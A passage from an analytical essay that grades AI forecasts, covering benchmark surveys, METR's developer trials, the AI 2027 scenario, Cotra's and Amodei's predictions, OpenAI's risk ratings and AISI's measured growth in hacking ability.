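| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
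| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the share that should have. This is the best evidence in the record that people can forecast AI benchmarks with about the right amount of uncertainty. However, only about a third of the participants gave usable intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

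The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly an accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points below the final result, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that o3 had passed that median before 2025 began. The median of the later forecasts was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was nearly right because it combined the two groups.

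The organisers told participants that the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median participant expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have led to 72%, halving the error. Participants also overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high scores on the test.

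An old figure distorted the revenue forecast too. The starting value of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting value, so the correction removes roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Participants greatly overestimated public concern about technology, so they didn't underestimate everything connected with AI.

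### The first answers for 2026

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, is newer, and most of its questions are still open. In late 2025 its members forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the final result for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the median forecast for 2026 was less than half the outcome, and the median forecast for 2030 was reached almost five years early.

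A reader pointed out, though, that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved just one, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, so the size of the error is uncertain, although its direction is clear.

On 2 June, the Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, which was 3.4 hours. This was already too low, because METR had added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, at about four hours by Naam's reading. The final figure should be at least four hours, unless METR lowers its estimate because of its longer tasks.

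The institute's own trend lines for ForecastBench were also too slow. In March 2026, they projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in the spring of 2027, 12 to 14 months later. In July, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably already happened, eight to ten months earlier than projected.

Not everyone accepts that outcome. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the forecasters it tested did worse on these questions than the price they were given, and none did reliably better. If an AI system and a group of superforecasters both stay near the price, they will get similar scores whether or not they are equally skilled. The objection doesn't apply to the other half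 of the test, which draws its questions from data series. AI systems had caught up on that half in May.

### What programmers expected from AI

Forecasts about AI's practical effects can fail even over a few months. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

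With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but all the groups had predicted a speedup. Even after finishing, the developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. The trial showed that forecasters can't rely on developers' own estimates, which are often the only evidence available.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the original group and by 4% for the new developers. Both confidence intervals include a small slowdown. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), reports a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and of 5% to 25% in different situations.

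METR considers its new results unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the trial, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks that would have shown the largest gains from AI.

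Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticised people who shared the 18% figure as a finding. The figure also can't show that the economists were right, because they had forecast the effect of early-2025 tools and were wrong about those. A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that AI would be speeding up such developers by 2026 was probably right, but METR has no clean measurement to confirm this. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them, so METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and other designs.

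### Why one-year forecasts sometimes did better

The 2025 survey forecast benchmarks much better than XPT did, partly because its horizon was shorter. If a forecaster thinks an ability doubles every seven months and it actually doubles every four, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three.

But a short horizon wasn't enough in 2021, when Hypermind's forecasters missed the MATH score by 38 points in ten months. Several other short-range forecasts failed too. They have something in common, which becomes visible when the forecasts are sorted by the best score at the time:

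| Forecast | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | About 10% | 40.7% |
| MATH, 2021 | About 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 7% | 14% | At least 33% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% (in fact 45%) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

When the best score was below 10%, the outcome was two to four times the forecast. When it was above 20%, the largest miss was 20 points. Near zero, AI can improve a lot without solving many more problems, so forecasters have hardly any trend to extend. Once models begin to solve typical problems on the test, the score climbs quickly. Near the top, errors shrink again because no score can exceed 100%. Revenue has no such ceiling, which may be one reason the revenue forecast missed by more. Six forecasts are too few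 to prove this pattern, and four of them came from the same forecasters.

By the summer of 2022, AI had reached 50% on MATH and a higher score on MMLU, so a low starting score doesn't explain XPT's errors. The three-year horizon probably mattered more.

The forecasters were also different people. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of its participants expected human-level AI by 2030. Expecting fast progress can make forecasts more accurate in a fast year, but it doesn't seem to explain the accuracy here. Within the survey, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance.

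Learning from earlier mistakes probably helped. In 2022, one XPT participant cited Steinhardt's results on MATH as a warning not to underestimate progress again. By the end of 2024, every serious forecaster had seen several such surprises. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and the later ones for FrontierMath suggest that some had overcorrected. The LEAP forecasts show that forecasters still misjudge progress.

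Forecasters have also expected too much. In an early set of 41 yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, most of them open for only a few months, the median forecaster's probabilities implied that about 17 developments would happen, but only 11 did. In some cases nobody had tried to improve a score, or a team had met the technical conditions but hadn't submitted its work to a journal, as the question required. Forecasts about the best score on a popular benchmark rarely fail for lack of attempts, because several companies compete to raise it.

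## What became of scenarios and dated public predictions

Survey and tournament organisers write their questions before anyone answers them. Scenario writers and heads of AI companies choose what to predict and how to word it, so a grader later has to turn their words into something measurable. Two graders can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a prediction came true.

### AI 2027 against its own schedule

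*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and Lifland's was around 2032. The authors therefore expected reality to fall behind the scenario, so a pace multiplier (progress made divided by progress forecast) somewhat below 1 is consistent with their expectations.

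In its first grading, in February 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. Some of the main results were:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
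| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario's forecasters called progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. Measured from their baseline of 72%, models had gained only 2.5 of the expected 13 points, about a fifth of the forecast pace. That baseline was roughly the o3 score that the organisers of the 2025 survey had refused to count. A commenter on the forum LessWrong put the best score at the scenario's publication at about 64%. Measured from there, models gained about 10.5 of the expected 21 points, or half the forecast pace.

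Valuation shows how quickly a grade can change. In February, valuation was moving at 44% of the forecast pace, but within months one of the forecasters wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that it was about on trend. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money, so a grade taken just before a funding round can look much worse than one taken just after.

The second grading, in August 2026, put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, after the AI Futures Project had removed some older benchmark and computing predictions. Dropping SWE-bench probably raised the result, while dropping the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, may have lowered it. The graders also began to estimate AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models, and did not grade the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data. The least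 accurate prediction was about public concern over AI, which had not increased in the survey they used. The graders thought AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey.

The scenario was also wrong about the Chinese government. Its mid-2026 passage, "China Wakes Up", has the government merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority. The authors, who say they aren't China experts, concluded that this hadn't happened, reasoning that they would probably have heard if it had. The passage's technical forecast was more accurate. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the authors cite an estimate of about seven months.

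### The mistaken graph

The scenario team also published a graph of METR's 80% time horizon, with a curve on which each doubling took 15% less time than the last. They ran out of time to plot the output of their more detailed AI timelines model, so they drew a simpler curve that reached a "superhuman coder" at about the intended date. This curve rose much faster in 2025 than the model's typical path to the same date.

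Readers took the graph for the forecast. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader noted in August 2025 that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The reader called this strong evidence against the scenario's model. Four hours is more than three doublings from 25 minutes, so the objection was sound as a criticism of the graph.

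When the forecasters graded their prediction, the measured horizon was moving at 0.66 times the pace shown in their graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their April 2025 model. The forecast was therefore either far too fast or slightly too slow, depending on the comparison. The second comparison seems the fairer test of the model, but the forecasters had to choose the typical path after publication, when many of the measurements were already known.

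An outside critic writing as titotal had pointed out the problem with the curve. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* says the forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding bugs and mistakes. The main correction to the model would have made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

The time-horizon forecast was on pace at the end of 2025, but it may not hold for 2026. The corrected path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by December 2026. By Naam's reading, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours in the spring, so the horizon would have to double almost five times in about eight months. At four months per doubling, it would double twice. An even steeper path, drawn by hand for the newer forecasting model, reaches about a year of work by the same date.

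### Grades from outside

People who grade their own scenario decide which predictions count, how to average them and which starting values to revise. There is little sign that Kokotajlo and Lifland used this freedom to improve their grade. They reported that reality was behind their scenario, published their estimates in a spreadsheet and lowered their estimate of how much AI had sped up research in early 2025, which made their grade worse. Kokotajlo's group later suggested that this revision was arguably too harsh. However, an outsider, rather than the forecasters, found the mistakes in the model.

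Outsiders have graded the predictions less systematically. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, judged that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, "roughly one month behind". A commenter replied that August was only about four months after the scenario's publication, so a month's delay meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than forecast.

The *AI 2027 tracker*, another forum post, classified 27 of the scenario's 53 tracked predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track a year after publication. Only 14 of those were confirmed, and calling a prediction "on track" is itself a forecast. The tracker listed another 4 predictions as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Much of the scenario therefore still had no outcome.

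Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate recent forecasts. This judgment is only partly independent, because he relies on the AI 2027 authors' own range of 70% to 90%. In the one comparison he adds himself, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

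The same people also made forecasts in the 2025 survey. The AI Futures Project reports that its own Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 participants, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. These are good results, but they cover only staff who agreed to be named, and a colleague judged the outcomes. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

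By late November 2026 the AI Futures Project had not published a third grading of AI 2027, although important new evidence had appeared. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. thezvi concluded that reality was several months ahead of AI 2027. Naam, writing the same month, thought reality was far behind the scenario, because AI reliably handled only short tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google.

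The two figures of 1.9 measure different things. The scenario compares research with AI to research without it, counting only software improvements. METR compared the growth of benchmark scores, which also depends on computing power, with growth in a period when AI was already helping somewhat. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, its contribution was closer to 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The estimate still suggests that AI's speed-up of research, which was well behind schedule in both gradings, has largely caught up, at least inside one company.

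Graders don't always agree on what a scenario's main predictions were. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026) originally called revenue the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a reader objected that it wasn't yet April. Another grader, in a scorecard also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), thought the clearest miss was the claim that open models would fall behind. That scorecard lists three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

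### Eight years of yearly predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a reason. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the authors counted 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses.

That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials. The choice matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. Its success rate is 20% under the strict rule and 45% under the lenient one. In earlier years, only 8 of 59 predictions were partials. The authors advise readers to be suspicious of partials because they award these grades themselves. They also publish each prediction's original wording so that others can dispute the grade.

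Neither percentage shows how good the forecasters are, because they attach no probabilities to their predictions. A 48% success rate would be excellent for events with a 10% chance and poor for events with an 80% chance. The forecasters say most of their predictions concern unlikely events, but nobody can check that without probabilities.

With half credit, predictions about companies' products and behaviour scored 75% and those about research 63%. Predictions about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%, but there were only four on each topic. Like AI 2027, these forecasts seem to have been more accurate about technology than about governments.

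Many of the predictions marked as misses came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A one-year deadline gives a quick verdict, but it also leaves some predictions that were right about the direction of events recorded simply as failures.

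### Numbers registered for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave medians and, for some questions, 20th and 80th percentiles.

| Measure | Known in January | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | At least 16 hours (May) |
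| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given | 167 (September) |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion | $100 billion without xAI (July) |

After only seven weeks, she considered her January forecast too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. If it doubled every four months from 16 hours in early April, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it would reach about 75 hours by then, well above her January forecast but below her March one. METR's older tasks couldn't show which forecast was closer, a problem she had allowed for in her 80th percentile.

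The index forecast, for which Cotra essentially extended the existing trend by a year, has held up much better. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points in September, and at the usual growth of about 15 points a year, the best score would pass 169 in late October or November. Newer models have since come out, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon took turns at the top of a different index, so 167 may already be out of date.

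Her revenue forecast was probably too low. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, more than triple what it was seven months earlier. At that growth rate, it would reach around $230 billion in December, which is still inside her range.

Todd also registered forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his account, the score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many of the benchmark's problems between those two dates, which may account for part of the rise, but the corrections can't explain why his forecast was off by three years.

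Cotra also made ten forecasts about tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and five harder ones at 20%. She checked them in August with help from two AI models, as she describes in a later post on Planned Obsolescence:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
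| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a publishable paper from scratch | Ambiguous |

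Cotra concluded that AI was managing the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count doesn't clearly support that. If AI was equally likely to manage each task at any time during the year, her probabilities imply about three successes out of ten by 13 August. The actual number was between two and five, depending on how the uncertain cases are counted. Her conclusion is more plausible if AI needed most of the year to become good enough, because she should then have expected fewer successes by August. She also points out that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so her list would overstate what AI can do more generally.

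### "90% of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Unlike most public statements about AI, the prediction has a number and a deadline, but he didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as AI writing it.

Suppose an AI writes 9,000 of the 10,000 new lines of code at a company in one week. Reviewers throw away half of the AI's lines and keep all of the human ones. The AI then wrote 90% of the new lines but only 82% of the lines kept. If companies like this write 5% of the world's new code, and AI writes 30% of the new code everywhere else, AI's share of all new code that week is 33%.

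The verdicts differ accordingly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Amodei's prediction as missed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it as charitably as possible, as being about Anthropic's own code, and still judged it untrue seven months later. By then Amodei had claimed that it was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but he qualified this when his interviewer pressed him. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more forgiving after a year, concluding that Amodei was wrong mainly because he had oversimplified.

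Anthropic's later figures don't settle the matter either. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But in June Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May. The lower number came later, so Cherny was probably using a different measure or speaking loosely.

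By the stricter measure, Anthropic's share was above 80% fourteen months after the prediction, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The prediction was therefore at least several months too early for Anthropic, unless the share had passed 90% and then fallen back. It was still right about an enormous change that many people thought absurd. For the world's code as a whole, it had almost certainly not come true by the deadline.

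Even if the 90% figure were true, it would be a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of progress. Hardly needing engineers is a different and much later milestone, though someone who hears that AI writes nearly all the code may think the company has reached it.

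Todd thinks company leaders' predictions are usable if adjusted for delay, because what they expected in six months has tended to take six to eighteen. In January 2026, Amodei said the industry was six to twelve months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish. Todd's adjustment would move the deadline for that prediction from January 2027 to as late as 2029. But Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with a July 2025 prediction, called "pure fantasy" by the AI critic Gary Marcus, of the progress in mathematics that almost all forecasters missed.

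### How soon the grades came

| Prediction | Made | First grade | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's time horizon | January 2026 | March 2026, by Cotra | 7 weeks |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Autumn 2025, by an outsider | About 6 months |
| 90% of the code | March 2025 | October 2025, by an outsider | 7 months |
| Cotra's ten tasks | January 2026 | August 2026, by Cotra | 7 months |
| State of AI Report | Yearly | Next edition, by its authors | About 12 months |

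The State of AI Report has the longest wait in this table, but it is the only entry in which every prediction that has come due has a final verdict. The early grades mostly show whether a forecast is on course. Of the 12 prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger lists, only five had a final verdict by August 2026. One of the five, which predicted a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The success rate is low partly because the site looks for the loudest predictions.

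Vague wording hindered checking more than distant deadlines did. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger marks that prediction as missed. AI 2027 says that in 2025 AIs "function more like employees", and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate. Both verdicts are reasonable, because neither prediction specifies how many agents must do how much work. In her yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor similarly finds "AGI" less and less useful as a term for predictions.

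Other claims were clear enough to check, but there was no public evidence to check them against. AI 2027 forecast the size of the largest training run, which companies keep secret. The AI 2027 team guesses that by early 2026 no leading company had done a run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, but admits it could easily be wrong. Cotra's birthday party prediction has the same problem, though an afternoon's experiment could go a long way towards settling it. Her two AI assistants gave different answers on whether an AI had probably organised a party already without anyone documenting it.

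A few of AI 2027's statements were too safe to be useful as predictions. For example, it says that companies train their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, but acknowledges that they already did so when it was published. Its claims about whether such training makes a model honest are far more important and much harder to grade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's first grading remarked that nobody can confirm that a model was aligned, and that such a claim can be tested only when something goes badly wrong.

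## How forecasts of AI risks are checked

Nobody has to wait for a disaster to check every warning about AI. Forecasts about dangerous abilities, for example, can get an answer within months. The wait usually grows as a forecast gets closer to actual harm:

| Subject of the forecast | What settles it | Wait in recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| A company's danger rating | The company announces the rating | 1 to 2 months after the company's own warning |
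| A dangerous ability | Somebody tests new models | About 3 months until new results overtook the estimated trend |
| How much AI helps people do something dangerous | Researchers run a controlled trial | 8 months from the start of the trial to publication |
| A harmful event | The victim, the developer or an investigator reports it | Days or weeks after the event, if it happens |
| A catastrophe by 2100 | The event happens or the century ends | Possibly decades |

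The risk forecasts that can be checked soonest are the least directly about the harms people fear. A forecast that a company will raise its model's danger rating, for example, can come true without the model harming anyone, and a model with a low rating can still do harm.

### Forecasting a company's danger ratings

AI Digest's 2025 survey included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings by the end of the year. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and the outcomes, from which the Brier scores follow:

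| Risk area | Rise in the rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) | None |

The three questions with an outcome average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If graders leave out the weapons question, which the organisers once planned to resolve as Ambiguous, the average improves to 0.14. The forecasters therefore look poor or fairly good depending on one decision about a framework that OpenAI rewrote while the question was open.

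The same question ran on Metaculus, where nine forecasters put the chance at 40% in July 2025. To resolve as yes, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) required OpenAI to report a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). OpenAI now rates biological and chemical risks as one category, so somebody has to decide whether a High rating in that category meets the old wording.

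Epoch AI read the reasons that forecasters gave for their low figure. Under OpenAI's old framework, a model could be rated High if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give people with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many forecasters argued that the first was very hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also didn't expect models to give non-experts much help, which Epoch AI considers their main mistake. When either of two conditions is enough, a forecaster has to consider both, because the chance of meeting at least one can be higher than the chance of meeting either alone. For example, if the chances are independent and equal to 10% and 25%, the combined chance is about 33%.

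OpenAI has often raised a model's risk rating before it was sure the higher rating was warranted, though some forecasters had expected it to avoid admitting to higher risks.

### OpenAI's own warnings

OpenAI has published three warnings that its models were approaching a new level, and each time it declared the level within two months:

| Level | Warning | Declaration | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
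| High in biology | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 |
| High in cybersecurity | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 57 |
| Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 |

OpenAI could test its models before anyone else knew what they could do, so this forecasting record is less impressive than it looks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came out the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, based on tests from the previous few days. The next 25 days were mostly spent finishing the assessment of a model that already existed.

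Two of the warnings were also worded in a way that made them almost impossible to get wrong. In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, which would have remained true even if later tests had put Astra below it. The December warning, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), said the company was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level. It cited scores on hacking competitions, which had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) turned this planning assumption into a probability, so anyone grading the headline would be grading a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

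Only the biology warning was a plain forecast. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level, at which they could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. The forecast could have come true early, but it could never have failed because OpenAI gave no date.

The declarations also differ in strength. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said in its safety report that it was treating the model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The February 2026 rating in cybersecurity was also precautionary. OpenAI has kept using this wording for later models. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* says the company is "treating" the launch as High in biology and chemistry, partly because the model scores at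 least as well as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had treated the same way. One of the tests behind that comparison uses proprietary data, so outsiders can't repeat it.

Precaution is sensible for safety, but it means a question can resolve Yes while the danger is still uncertain. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance that models would be dangerous, the question resolves Yes even if OpenAI treats a model as dangerous only as a precaution. Forecasters therefore have to predict OpenAI's caution as well as the model's ability.

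OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company now believes that Astra meets the threshold for a Critical rating. One way to meet it is to find and exploit previously unknown security flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but OpenAI itself decided whether it amounts to "many" critical systems. Anyone writing a forecasting question who wanted an independent answer would have to name another judge.

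OpenAI also controls the scale. It published the framework in December 2023, rewrote it in April 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026, about 16 months apart each time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A question about one of these levels with a deadline three years away would probably still be open when OpenAI changed the definitions it depends on, as happened within months to the persuasion question.

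### How fast hacking ability grows

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, provides a more independent check. It measures time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. Each task is to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained computer system, and AISI records or estimates how long the task takes an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

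In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. By May, when it published AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The differences add up over the almost five doublings between 16 minutes and eight hours:

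| Estimate | Doubling time | Wait from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 48 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 39 months |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 28 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 23 months |

A forecaster who extended AISI's November trend from the release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 would have expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks around the end of 2028. The February trend would have moved that forecast to late summer 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

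Six tasks are too few to prove that the model's 80% horizon had passed eight hours. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. AISI had also timed few people on the six longest tasks, and its experts may have over- or underestimated the rest. But the horizon would have to be far shorter than it looks to put either estimate back on schedule.

AISI's setup probably makes the models look weaker than they are, because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI sets this limit so that it can compare newer models with older ones. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model, so the surprise came from new models rather than from one unusual result in the old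 data.

AISI says its curve isn't a prediction, so it would be unfair to count its November estimate of eight months as a failed forecast. But other people do use such figures to forecast, and they had to use an old one. The eight-month estimate appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the February estimate was internal until May, when AISI published it and reported that two models had already exceeded it.

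A model that can hack in tests won't necessarily cause harm. AISI also runs two larger tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a small simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. An earlier version had never completed the second range, so an update to the same model changed the answer to whether it could do so from No to Yes. However, nobody defends these networks, and the attacker starts with access to them, so the results don't show how often the model would succeed against a company with a working security team.

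### What experts expected AI to know about viruses

Forecasts about biological weapons usually concern what an AI model knows and how much that knowledge helps someone who wants to do harm. The Forecasting Research Institute studied both by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various abilities.

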